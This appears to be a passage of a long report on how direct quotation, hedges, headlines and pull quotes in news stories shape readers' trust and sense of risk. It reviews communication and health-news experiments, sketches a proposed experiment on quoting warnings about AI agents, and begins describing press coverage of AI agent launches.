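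Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, tested whether news stories are more accurate when they include a fresh quotation, meaning one not copied from the press release. They added 129 Dutch press releases and 185 news stories from 2015 to the British sample, and could check 658 stories for exaggerated causal claims. Stories with a fresh quotation were no more accurate than the rest, as 27.7 percent of them contained exaggeration, compared with 26.4 percent of stories without one. Most fresh quotations came from the scientists who had done the research, who usually summarised it, stressed its importance or called for more.

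Stories that quoted an independent expert exaggerated less often (13.0 percent) than stories that did not (28.1 percent), an odds ratio of 2.6. In a BBC report on chocolate and heart disease, for instance, a dietitian from the British Heart Foundation pointed out that the study "didn't explore what it is about chocolate that could help".

That finding is based on 46 stories, six of which contained exaggerations. At the rate of the other stories, about thirteen would have, so the result depends on some seven articles. The researchers wanted a larger sample before drawing a firm conclusion. The expert may also not be the cause of the lower rate, since a reporter with the time and inclination to find an outside expert has probably also read the paper more carefully.

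### How the findings fit together

Pei and Jurgens found that journalists tone claims down, while Sumner and colleagues found that 39 percent of news stories about correlations made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Both can be true, partly because stories can be more cautious on average while many still exaggerate. If six stories in ten are slightly more cautious than the research and four are slightly bolder, the average story is more cautious even though 40 percent exaggerate.

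The studies also measured different things. Suppose a paper reports that wine drinkers had a 31 percent higher rate of some cancer, and a newspaper prints "Wine might increase cancer risk by about a third". Pei and Jurgens's model would probably score the newspaper as less certain than the paper, because of "might" and "about". Sumner and colleagues would count the same sentence as an exaggeration despite the hedges, because the paper reported a correlation and "might increase" is two steps higher on their seven-point scale of causal strength. Bossema and colleagues used a five-point scale that puts "associated with" and "might cause" on the same step, so they would not have counted it as an exaggeration.

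A study's findings can also depend on which part of a story the researchers read. Sumner and colleagues took a story's main causal claim from its headline and first two sentences. Pei and Jurgens's software searched the text for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", which are more common further down. A story with a bold headline and a careful sixth paragraph could therefore count as exaggerated in one study and cautious in the other. Fortune and The Decoder both ran articles about Karpathy that were more balanced than the phrases displayed above them.

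None of these studies covered AI, and the method would be hard to apply to it because health reporters usually have a peer-reviewed paper to compare with the press release, whereas the only source for a claim about an agent is often a company's announcement or a remark on a stage. The British findings on press releases do resemble the drone story, in which the error was already in the society's summary before most reporters saw it. An independent AI researcher would probably have asked what software the Air Force had trained, but a reporter would not have needed an outside expert, since calling Hamilton and asking when the test took place would have been enough.

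## What direct quotation does to readers' judgments

A reporter who hears that a product is unsafe can quote the complaint directly or paraphrase it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether this choice affects readers' judgments when the facts are the same, by giving people versions of a news story that present a speaker's statement differently. Some asked what readers thought about the issue, while others asked how credible the article seemed or what impression the speaker made. Direct quotation swayed opinions on the issue in the best-known of these experiments, but it has seldom made an article more believable.

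### Opinions on the issue

*The Impact of Quotation in News Reports on Issue Perception* (Gibson and Zillmann, 1993) compared versions of a report on amusement park safety. One version directly quoted people who thought the parks were unsafe, another paraphrased the same testimony, and a third included no testimony. Readers of the direct quotations judged the parks less safe than readers of the other versions did. The effect appeared in print but not on radio.

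Of the experiments on quotation marks, this one is the closest to coverage of AI agents because the researchers asked about a danger. People also choose to use both amusement parks and agents, which matters for how they perceive the risk. But most people know what a roller coaster is, while many readers of stories about agents have never seen one work.

The amusement-park testimony all supported one side. In *Effects of Citation in Exemplifying Testimony on Issue Perception*, Gibson and Zillmann (1998) gave people a magazine-style report on an issue with two sides. Versions of the report quoted both sides, paraphrased both, or quoted either side and paraphrased the other. Readers moved towards the quoted side, most of all when the report paraphrased the opposing side. The researchers detected no presentation bias, which suggests that readers did not notice the imbalance.

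That result suggests that equal space doesn't guarantee balance. Suppose an article about a browser agent quotes two sentences from the product manager and paraphrases a security researcher in two more. Readers would probably lean towards the manager, even though each side has one source and the same amount of space. A reporter could easily write such an article unintentionally, since the company's press office supplies finished sentences and the researcher's telephone answer needs tidying.

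A later experiment on politics gives weaker support. Gaskins, Barabas and Jerit (2020), in *Qualitative Quotes*, asked American students whether they favoured a higher federal tax on petrol. In the control group, which read about tornadoes, 28 percent did. The figure was 35 percent among students who read a story with poll figures showing support for action on greenhouse gases, and 38 percent when the story also quoted a Democrat and a Republican who wanted change.

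The extra three points could easily have been due to chance. Even the ten-point gap between the control group and the group with quotations passed only a lenient statistical test. The quotations also included reasons that the other version lacked, so even a larger difference would not have shown that the quotation marks caused it.

### The credibility of the article

Most experiments have not found that readers trust an article more when it contains quotations. We would expect them to if they took quotation marks as a sign that somebody had checked a claim.

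In 1974, Weaver and colleagues gave journalism students newspaper articles with either direct quotations or paraphrases. The students rated the two kinds about equally accurate, objective, believable, readable, interesting and colourful. The researchers concluded that "quotation marks simply do not make that much difference".

The main exception is *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* (Sundar, 1998), in which 48 people read six stories on a website, three with quotations and three without. They rated the stories with quotations higher in credibility and quality, but did not like them more or find them more newsworthy. However, the stories without quotations did not attribute their information to any source. Readers may therefore have rated the quoted stories higher because those stories showed where their information came from, which a paraphrase with a named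 source would also have done.

James Matthews (2012) compared an article without direct quotations to versions that quoted government, security or police sources. Readers found all of them equally credible.

A 2019 Dutch experiment also measured engagement, because journalism textbooks recommend quotations as a way to hold readers. Each of the 123 participants read one of four versions of a newspaper narrative about a depressed man who killed his wife. One version had ten quotations of what people said or thought during the events, such as the man's young son asking why he no longer smiled. Another had ten quotations from the later court hearing, a third had five of each, and the last had none. The four groups did not differ reliably in how absorbed they said they were, or in how credible and realistic they found the story.

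About 31 people read each version, so that experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between versions, roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A murder told from the murderer's point of view may also grip readers with or without quotations. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

How credible readers find a source's words may depend more on who the source is than on whether they are quoted directly. Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and whether the source had a political connection to the subject. Each feature had little or no effect alone, but together they produced a noticeable change in credibility. Readers of AI coverage may similarly judge a quotation from an unnamed employee of an AI company differently from the same sentence by a named professor.

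Quotation can even lower an article's credibility. Dumitrescu and Ross (2020), in *Embedding, Quoting or Paraphrasing*, adapted a news story about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The story included three angry tweets by then-President Donald Trump. Some participants saw the tweets as embedded posts, with Trump's photograph and the number of likes. Others read the same words in quotation marks, and a third group read a neutral paraphrase.

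The 210 Democrats in the final sample thought the article more accurate, fairer and more complete when it paraphrased the tweets than when it quoted them in plain text. The 275 Republicans trusted the article less when it quoted the tweets in plain text than when it embedded or paraphrased them. Dumitrescu and Ross suggest that Democrats felt the article gave too much space to opinion, and that Republicans suspected the journalist of editing the tweets while claiming to reproduce them in full.

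### Impressions of the speaker

The students in the 1974 experiment found people who were quoted directly more emotional and more dramatic than people whose words the reporter had paraphrased, but no more believable or precise. If this holds for coverage of AI agents, a researcher who gives a measured warning may seem more agitated when a newspaper quotes her than when it paraphrases her.

Dumitrescu and Ross asked how sincere, trustworthy, knowledgeable and intelligent Trump seemed. In simple comparisons, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly among Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then analysed whether the posts affected ratings through emotion. Republicans who saw the embedded posts were more likely than those who read the paraphrase to feel hopeful or proud because of Trump. In that analysis, the embedded posts raised Trump's warmth rating by 1.57 points and his competence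 rating by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Plain quotation marks had no such effect compared with paraphrase. The difference may therefore come from the photograph, the larger space or the thousands of likes, rather than from Trump's exact words. An article that embeds an executive's post about a new agent has the same features, but readers are unlikely to feel as strongly about most technology executives as Republicans did about Trump.

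### Vivid cases and dull numbers

The usual explanation for the effect of quotation on opinion is exemplification theory, which communication researchers associate mainly with Zillmann. According to the theory, people judge how common or serious something is largely from the individual cases, or exemplars, they see in the news. A case is easier to understand and remember than a percentage, so it influences their judgment more, even when the percentage is better evidence.

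Gaskins and colleagues describe a typical demonstration, which Zillmann and others published in 1996. Participants read an article that said 30 percent of family farms lose money each year and quoted both successful and failing farmers. When most of the quotations came from failing farms, readers overestimated the share of farms that lose money, even though the article gave the correct figure. Estimates were more accurate when a third of the quotations came from failing farms.

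The farm experiment helps explain why Koehler's participants misjudged how much the critics agreed about films after reading two opposed reviews, even with a table of every verdict in front of them. Articles about agents often lack even a figure like the 30 percent, because nobody has counted how many sessions end in a deleted folder or a wrong payment. If such an article quotes three people whose agents went wrong, readers have no figure to correct their impression of how often that happens.

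Journalists do not pick the people they quote at random. Gaskins and colleagues traced people quoted in *New York Times* stories about opinion polls back to the original surveys and identified 282 of them with near certainty. The pollsters' interviewers had marked almost 94 percent of these people as talkative and willing to speak to a reporter, compared with 36 percent of respondents the newspaper did not quote.

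Across 26 comparisons totaling 5,480 people, messages with exemplars persuaded somewhat more than messages with statistics or without exemplars. But the advantage depends on the subject. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined earlier experiments on anecdotes and statistics in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. They found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, and statistics when engagement was low, for instance when the threat was mild, did not concern health or affected someone else.

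The theory fits the broad pattern of the experiments on quotation marks. If the theory is right, a vivid case should change what readers think of amusement parks but not necessarily what they think of the newspaper, and the evidence that quotation affects opinion is stronger than the evidence that it affects credibility. The 1974 students' impression that quoted speakers were more dramatic also fits, because drama is part of what makes a case vivid.

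The details fit less well. In the amusement-park experiment, readers of the paraphrase learned about the same complaints as readers of the quotations, so a contrast between cases and statistics can't explain the difference. The quotation marks must have made the same cases more vivid, in which case the Dutch readers should have found the quotations more engaging. They didn't, though an experiment of that size could have missed a small difference.

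Clark and Gerrig's account of quotation as demonstration implies that a recorded voice on radio should have more effect than print, because it restores the tone that print leaves out. A newsreader reading out someone else's testimony might have less effect, since listeners can't hear quotation marks. The account doesn't easily explain the petrol tax result, where two lively quotations added almost nothing to the poll figures. Freling and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a tax is neither a health matter nor a frightening threat.

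Exemplification theory therefore helps journalists more in choosing sources than in deciding whether to quote or paraphrase them. In the farm experiment, the proportion of failing farmers in the story affected readers' judgments, and a reporter who only paraphrases can get that proportion wrong too.

### Headlines and enlarged quotations

Readers usually see a headline before any quotation in the article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a slanted headline can mislead people who then read an accurate article.

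According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates in the first experiment each read two factual articles and two opinion pieces. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent in the past year after falling by 10 percent over the decade, and stressed that the long decline mattered more. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and the others saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Those who had read misleading headlines on the factual articles scored 46 percent on average in a surprise quiz, against 58 percent for the rest, but they still predicted that the crime rate would fall.

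The opinion pieces produced the reverse pattern. Maria Konnikova's *New Yorker* article, reprinted by 5election as *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015), describes one that set a citizen's worries about genetically modified food against a scientist's view. The headline was either "GM foods may pose long-term health risks" or "GM foods are safe". It did not affect what students remembered, but those who saw the alarming one predicted much higher public health costs than the evidence in the article justified. Big Think describes a matching piece in which a member of a citizens' association disagreed with major health organisations about fluoride in drinking water. The headline swayed readers there too.

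Konnikova argues that readers recognised the burglary headline as misleading, because the whole article contradicted it, and corrected for it. In the opinion pieces, the headline only favoured one of two speakers, so readers had nothing obvious to correct. Most articles about the dangers of agents are more like the food story than the burglary story, because they present one person who is worried and another who is reassuring. A headline quoting either person would match part of the article, so readers would have little reason to distrust it.

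A headline may also affect how readers see people it does not mention. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone in the story. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, students rated the victim's face more negatively, even though the caption and text made clear who was in the picture.

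Ecker and colleagues give two reasons why reading on does not undo the damage. The headline steers readers towards one interpretation of everything below it, and people find it hard to update a first impression in memory. Their samples were small groups of students, but *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* later reported similar findings from an experiment with 1,674 participants and stories on three subjects. Its main results suggest that people understood and recognised most when they read the full article under an accurate headline, and that corrective information in the text was probably not enough to overcome a clickbait headline.

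Journalists tend to choose quotations that support the headline, so quotations seldom correct it. Gaskins and colleagues examined the remarks of nearly 1,400 poll respondents in the *New York Times* between 1980 and 2016. They found that 83 percent of the quotations supported the headline's claim and 16 percent contradicted it. Those headlines summarised polls, so the supporting quotations may often have represented the results accurately. Headlines about AI agents that quoted Karpathy's word "slop" gave readers one of his harshest words before any of his qualifications.

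Pull quotes, sentences that a designer lifts from an article and prints in large type, partly to break up the text, raise a similar problem. *The effects of one-sided quotation in extracted quotes on issue perception*, a Texas thesis, proposed testing whether they sway readers, on the reasoning that they combine a vivid example with a prominent place on the page. In 2001, Rhonda Gibson and two colleagues published a paper whose title states that they do, *Pull Quotes Shape Reader Perceptions of News Stories*. *Catching Attention with Automatic Pull Quote Selection*, a paper about software that chooses pull quotes, adds that they make articles more enjoyable and readable.

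A pull quote must be short, so it can omit a condition as easily as a partial quotation can. The headline experiments suggest that printing the full sentence two paragraphs away would not always correct the reader's impression.

### Angry neighbours and perceived risk

Readers also learn from quotations how other people feel about a danger. Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, distinguishes "hazard", the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, from "outrage", which depends on whether people trust those in charge, have some control and are treated fairly and courteously. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman and colleagues (1993) tested the effect of outrage with invented newspaper stories about pollution in New Jersey.

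In the first two experiments, every version of a story contained the same information about the danger, but a state environmental agency behaved well in some versions and badly in others. Participants rated the seriousness of the risk from 1 to 6.

| Story | Participants | Rating when the agency was responsive | Rating when the agency was unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking barrels of chemicals | 86 | 4.18 | 4.59 |
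| Planned waste incinerator | The same 86 | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Leaking barrels, rewritten | 156 | 2.65 | 4.96 |

The differences for the original two stories could easily have been due to chance. The difference for the third, rewritten story was very large, but the researchers had made the contrast between its two versions much stronger. In one version, the agency's spokesman handed out a list of the chemicals. In the other, he refused to name them, telling residents "you probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the townspeople went home furious. Participants who read this story also had to answer without looking back at it, whereas the first group could search theirs at home for the facts about risk.

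The third experiment, with 595 New Jersey residents, used a more realistic story about a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. In the calmer version, the woman living closest to the spill said she was "impressed" by the agency's promise to test her well. In the angrier version, she was "furious" that the agency would not test it. The researchers also varied how much technical detail the story gave. For one group, they made the danger about 100,000 times greater by raising the solvent's toxicity, the amount reaching people and the number of people exposed.

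Readers of the angrier story rated the risk 0.76 points higher, about a quarter of a standard deviation, on a 3-to-18 index combining worry, seriousness and importance. They were not significantly more willing to spend $500 on testing their water. Extra technical detail had no effect on perceived risk, and readers did not notice it. Making the spill 100,000 times worse slightly raised ratings of its seriousness but did not reliably change worry or the combined index.

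Sandman and colleagues conclude that outrage had the greatest influence of the three factors, but their data support a more cautious reading. The test of outrage compared about 500 people, whereas the test of seriousness used only two of the five groups, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one they found for outrage. Still, it is remarkable that such an enormous difference in danger changed readers' judgments so little. This may be because few readers know what dose of a solvent is harmful, while a word like "furious" takes no expertise to understand.

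Both versions of the story in these experiments quoted people, so the experiments did not compare quotation with paraphrase. The second and third experiments also changed the agency's conduct and the neighbours' reaction together, so nobody can tell which change frightened readers. The first changed only the agency's conduct, which had at best a weak effect on perceived risk. A reader might reasonably fear a spill more when the agency in charge refuses to test the wells.

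Stories about agents also involve a company that answers questions or evades them, a user who is calm or angry, and technical facts that most readers can't weigh. Quoting a furious customer may therefore make an agent seem more dangerous than a careful account of its error rate would. But the result for water tests suggests that readers might worry more without changing what they do. For example, they might still give an agent access to their email.

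### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments concerned AI agents. Researchers have tested hedges in science news and headlines about AI risk, but no published experiment seems to have varied the form of a quotation in a story about an agent, together with its hedge and its speaker. Such an experiment would be cheap. It could use a short news story about a new agent, identical for all participants except for one statement, which would take one of these forms:

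| | Condition kept | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "The agent could delete files you never mentioned, but only if you've given it full access," she said. | "The agent could delete files you never mentioned," she said. |
| Paraphrase | She said that the agent could delete files its user had never mentioned, but only with full access. | She said that the agent could delete files its user had never mentioned. |

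Half of the participants would read that "she" was an engineer at the company that built the agent, and the other half would read that she was a university researcher who had tested it. That makes eight versions, which a computer would assign at random.

After reading, participants would estimate how many of 1,000 users would lose files in a year, how bad the loss would be and how worried they would feel. They should estimate the number separately for users who had given the agent full access and users who had not. Participants who understood that the risk depended on full access would put the second number near zero. All participants would then rate the article's credibility and the speaker's honesty, competence and alarm separately, because the older experiments suggest that quotation can affect one of these without the others. Finally, they would choose how much access to give an agent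 on their own computer.

The sample would have to be much larger than the 48 or 123 readers of earlier studies. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations, is:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.25, about the size of Sandman's outrage effect, would take 256 people per group, or roughly 500 altogether. The same 500 could serve for all three comparisons, since each would split them in half, by whether they read a quotation, whether they read the condition and whether they hear from the company's engineer. The researchers would need about 2,000 people to find out whether dropping the condition misleads people more inside quotation marks than in a paraphrase, because that estimate is a difference between two differences and is less precise.

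Participants should not be able to return to the article while answering, since few people reread a newspaper article before forming an opinion. At the end, the researchers should ask whether the statement was in quotation marks, but keep everyone in the analysis whatever they answer. Readers can be swayed by a form they do not remember, and excluding them would hide the effect. In recent American experiments that changed "said" to "told me" or "told the reporter", only about half of the participants could identify which wording they had read.

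If quotation raised readers' estimates no matter who was speaking, vividness would be the likely explanation. If it raised them only when the company's engineer was quoted, readers would probably be treating her exact words as an admission. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with other harms, because Freling and colleagues' findings suggest that a vivid quotation may influence readers more in a story about losing control of an agent than in one about a botched restaurant booking.

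## What hedges do to readers' trust and sense of risk

Science stories often lack caveats. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is partly because writers think readers won't understand caveats or will find them boring. Many scientists and journalists also fear that admitting doubt makes a source look incompetent. Researchers have tested these beliefs by giving people the same story with and without its hedges.

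Most of these experiments measured interest or trust. Fewer measured perceived risk, which is a separate judgment. A reader can trust a scientist and be frightened by what she says, so a hedge that makes a source seem more honest may raise, lower or not change the reader's sense of risk.

### Whether caveats bore readers

Bott and colleagues presented nine shortened press releases as news stories. One reported that a dose of testosterone made people worse at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Some participants read only this finding. A second group also read that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and a third group read all of this plus a statement that the task was simple and missed other parts of the skill.

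In three experiments, readers thought the researchers more cautious when a story had a caveat, but found the story just as interesting and easy to understand. They stayed interested even though a caveat could have weakened the link that made the story worth telling. They also noticed the caution even though the caveats came at the end, when readers had probably already drawn their conclusions. People find it hard to revise a conclusion. In earlier experiments, participants who read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire still mentioned the cylinders after learning that the closet was empty.

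In a fourth experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases to publish. Neither caveats nor cautious headlines made a difference to their choices. Students who rejected a release rarely mentioned its caveat.

Real editors have more to lose from a dull story, but a trial with nine British press offices supports the same conclusion. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive a suggested change before publication. The change was a claim that better matched the evidence, a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or an irrelevant edit such as "drink" for "beverage". News outlets covered 53 percent of the releases assigned a statement about cause and effect and 56 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

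That comparison is crude, because press officers could refuse the suggestions and many of the other releases were already cautious. When the researchers grouped the releases by what they contained, those with such a statement did better, at 66 percent against 52 percent. But this grouping was not randomized, so the statements may not have caused the difference.

Evidence from social media gives more support to the belief that doubt puts people off. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used software to score how certain the wording was in more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings. When a post was one standard deviation less certain than the same user's other posts, it received about 4 percent fewer retweets. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version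 of each of ten posts and showed them to 292 people. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions, by 0.22 standard deviations, and expected them to interest their friends less.

That experiment probably exaggerates the harm an ordinary hedge does. In one pair of posts, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works or "suggests" that it "might potentially" work. A careful reporter would write neither, and the experiment didn't test a plainly worded version. Still, people scrolling through posts can ignore a dull one, whereas Bott's participants had agreed to read the stories. An editor therefore has more reason to worry about a hedge in a headline or a post than in the sixth paragraph of a story.

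### Who admits the doubt

A hedge can make readers trust a source more, depending on who voices it. In *Simplifying Science* (Jensen, 2007), 910 American students each read one of five news articles about cancer research. The articles contained no uncertainty, a little or a lot, and attributed any uncertainty either to the scientists who had done the research or to scientists who had not taken part. Students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the article contained more uncertainty and the scientists who had done the research admitted it.

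The hedges generally did not affect how much students learned. They may have helped students who worried little about cancer to answer questions about the article and hindered those who worried a lot, but the evidence for this was too weak to rely on. If so, the readers most frightened by a story about AI agents may get the least from its caveats.

Later experiments have not always found a benefit. Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues had 1,082 participants read cancer stories and found that hedging made them less fatalistic (*Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*). But a similar 2017 experiment with 880 people found that reporting a study's limitations had no reliable effect.

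Zhang (2016), in *Conflicting Health-Related Scientific Evidence in News Reports*, tested hedges in coverage of studies that disagreed about whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit. Participants read about the conflict in a single article or in two articles that each gave one side. The coverage either included or omitted the studies' limitations. Including them did not change how credible participants found the journalists or the scientists. Perhaps learning that two studies contradict each other already gives readers a stronger reason for doubt than any caveat could.

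Who expressed the doubt mattered again in Ratcliff and Wicke's *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science* (2022). They adapted a *Newsweek* article about genetic markers for depression so that either the study's own scientists or outsiders described the discovery as certain or uncertain. Overall, uncertainty made little difference. But Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, reports that credibility was highest when the study's own scientists admitted the doubts and lowest when outsiders raised them.

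This is probably because readers interpret the same words differently depending on who says them. A scientist who points out a weakness in her own study seems candid, because she has an interest in hiding it. When an outsider points it out, readers may conclude that experts disagree.

This creates a problem for coverage of agents. If a company's engineer says, "We haven't tested it on banking sites," readers may well trust the company more for admitting it. They may trust the company's claims less if a university researcher reports the same gap. The danger to a user's bank account is the same in both cases. A company can therefore gain trust by disclosing a flaw that it has done nothing to fix, while the independent expert who discovers the flaw makes the whole subject look disputed. Reporters still need that expert, because companies don't disclose every weakness.

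### Limits, ranges and disagreement

Experiments on uncertainty seem to contradict one another partly because researchers use the word for different things. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 papers reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total, and sorts them by the kind of uncertainty that participants read about.

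| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Usual effect on belief, credibility and willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Known gaps or limits | "We've only tested the agent on shopping sites." | Mixed |
| Numerical range or probability | "It pays the wrong amount in 2 to 6 of every 1,000 orders." | Positive or none |
| Expert disagreement | "Other researchers think the safeguard fails." | Negative or none |
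| Openness to revision | "Later research may change our view." | Mixed, with few experiments |

Seventeen of the papers reported that expert disagreement had a negative effect. Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement does more damage because readers learn that someone qualified believes the opposite, whereas a limit or a range only makes the claim less precise.

However, some of these "negative" effects are drops in how certain readers thought experts were. If experts really do disagree, an accurate article should have that effect. In Koehler's experiments, the effect was a distortion because the economists he quoted on each side came from a panel that mostly agreed.

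The results for ranges are also more mixed than the summary suggests. The review's table includes experiments by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic on chemical hazards, in which giving a range made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert. Many of the experiments in the review were small, and researchers may have left some results unpublished.

Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared all four kinds of uncertainty directly in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*. They gave 2,247 Americans simulated news articles about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of vibrating farm machinery. Most forms of uncertainty had no significant effect on belief, credibility or what people intended to do. Expert disagreement had small negative effects, but only in the articles about climate change.

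None of the 48 papers in the review concerned AI. The closest subject was nanotechnology, which was also new and unfamiliar to most people. In one experiment with 945 participants, describing both its benefits and its harms had no effect on beliefs or trust. The review's results may not hold for AI agents, since people could react differently to a technology that can act on their behalf.

### Words and numbers

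Readers react differently to a numerical range and a vague sentence, even when both express the same doubt. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

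The sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range had no reliable effect on either. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the figures, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the sentence, and had almost no effect on trust in the source.

Readers had some reason to prefer the range, because it showed how far off the figure might be. But in the second experiment, a range twice as wide did not make the figure seem more uncertain, probably because few people know how precisely a government can count the unemployed. Readers of a story about AI agents would have the same difficulty judging an error rate.

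Readers may not notice a one-word hedge. Participants who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" found the figure no more uncertain than did those who saw the number alone. A reporter who keeps only "estimated" probably won't lose readers' trust, but won't convey much doubt either.

The researchers then tested a live article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers in October 2019. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group thought the figure less certain, but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

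These experiments were about measurements of the past or present, whereas many warnings about agents are forecasts. Giving a range may be more likely to reduce trust when the number is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number.

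Few companies publish safety evaluations of their agents, so reporters often can't give a numerical range. That leaves verbal hedges, which lowered readers' trust more than ranges did in these experiments.

### When doubt makes a danger seem worse

In Johnson and Slovic's experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range made people trust the source more but also think the risk was greater. Trust and perceived risk therefore need to be measured separately. An official who gives a range to seem honest may succeed but also alarm the public.

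People also differ in how they respond to a range. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, participants in a follow-up study were evenly split over whether discussing a range made the government seem honest, and about a third thought it made the government seem less competent.

Uncertainty can be alarming in itself because people generally prefer known odds to unknown ones, a tendency psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one agent loses files for 5 users in every 1,000, and another does so for somewhere between 0 and 10. If every number in that range is equally likely, the expected loss is the same, but many people would choose the first agent because they would imagine the worst figure for the second. Hedges may also make a hazard seem poorly understood, which is part of what Slovic called unknown risk.

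The evidence on how hedges affect readers' sense of risk is uneven. One study that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, with 240 participants, found that giving a range for cancer risk increased worry about cancer but not the perceived risk. Another, with 169 participants, found that a range lowered perceived risk, but its message was meant to reassure people. The effect on fear may depend on whether the hedge qualifies a warning or a reassurance.

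### What happens when the hedge disappears

Removing a hedge from a warning usually makes the danger sound more likely. Changing "The agent may delete your files" to "The agent will delete your files" rules out the possibility that nothing will happen. An editor who changes "may" to "can" just to vary the wording probably strengthens the warning too. Adams and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into which phrases readers tell apart, classed "may", "might" and "could" as cautious, but grouped "can cause" with "causes" as a strong claim.

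Leaving out a condition can mislead readers in either direction. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's users give it full access to their computers, one in ten of those users loses a file in a year, and nobody else does. The share of all users who lose a file is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

A researcher might say of an AI agent, "One in ten users loses a file if they give it full access." The company might say, "Only one user in 200 loses a file, because most people limit its access." Both statements are accurate, but a reporter can make either one misleading by quoting only part of it. Without the condition about full access, the researcher's quotation overstates the average user's risk twentyfold. If the reporter cuts the company's explanation, someone who has granted full access may underestimate their own risk by the same factor.

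Removing the hedge from a reassurance generally makes the danger sound smaller. One experiment suggests why a newsroom might be tempted to do this. In April 2021, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues gave 415 American adults versions of a *Scientific American* article about research suggesting that the COVID-19 vaccine protected people even if they had no side effects (*Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, 2023). In the hedged versions, the article used words such as "may" and "could", and the scientists admitted that they didn't know why people reacted differently. The other versions used words such as "shows" and "will".

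Readers of the hedged versions trusted the scientists and the article less. They also viewed vaccination less favourably and were less willing to get vaccinated, even though every version said that a lack of side effects was no reason to worry. Readers seem to have extended their doubt about one detail to the vaccine itself. The effects were small, and the drops in trust and willingness to get vaccinated appeared mainly among people who didn't much like reading about uncertain science. The researchers did not measure perceived risk directly, so greater fear of the vaccine is only one possible explanation.

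This is the opposite of Jensen's result, although in both experiments the scientists who did the research admitted the doubt. The results may differ because people reading about the vaccine had an urgent decision to make and wanted a clear answer. People deciding whether to let an agent handle their email might react the same way, but someone reading about agents out of curiosity might respond more like Jensen's students.

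A reassurance without caveats can damage trust more than a hedged one if it proves wrong. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* notes that many news organisations reported that masks were unnecessary against COVID-19, without adding that scientists did not yet understand how much masks could help. When the advice changed, people who had read only the unhedged version had reason to think that the experts or the press had misled them. A newspaper would face the same problem if it dropped the words "in our tests so far" from a company's claim that its agent had never made an unapproved payment, and a reader's agent then spent money without asking.

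## How launches of AI agents are quoted

Outsiders can rarely compare a quotation from an interview with what the speaker said. Quotations about a product launch are easier to check because the developer publishes its claims and warnings in writing, usually on the day of the first news reports. Four launches show how reporters used that material: OpenAI's Operator in January 2025, the same company's ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the free agent OpenClaw with the social network Moltbook in early 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. These examples are only illustrative, because all four attracted far more attention than most agents do, and other articles about them might give a different picture.

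### Why launch reports rely on the developer

Anthropic announced its two models on Monday, 9 November 2026. That afternoon, Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted a report from the technology site TechCrunch, and by the next day other websites were carrying reports from Reuters and AFP. On 11 November, peralice (2026) described one of the earliest outside tests in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and called the results "very tentative" because the work had taken only a couple of days.

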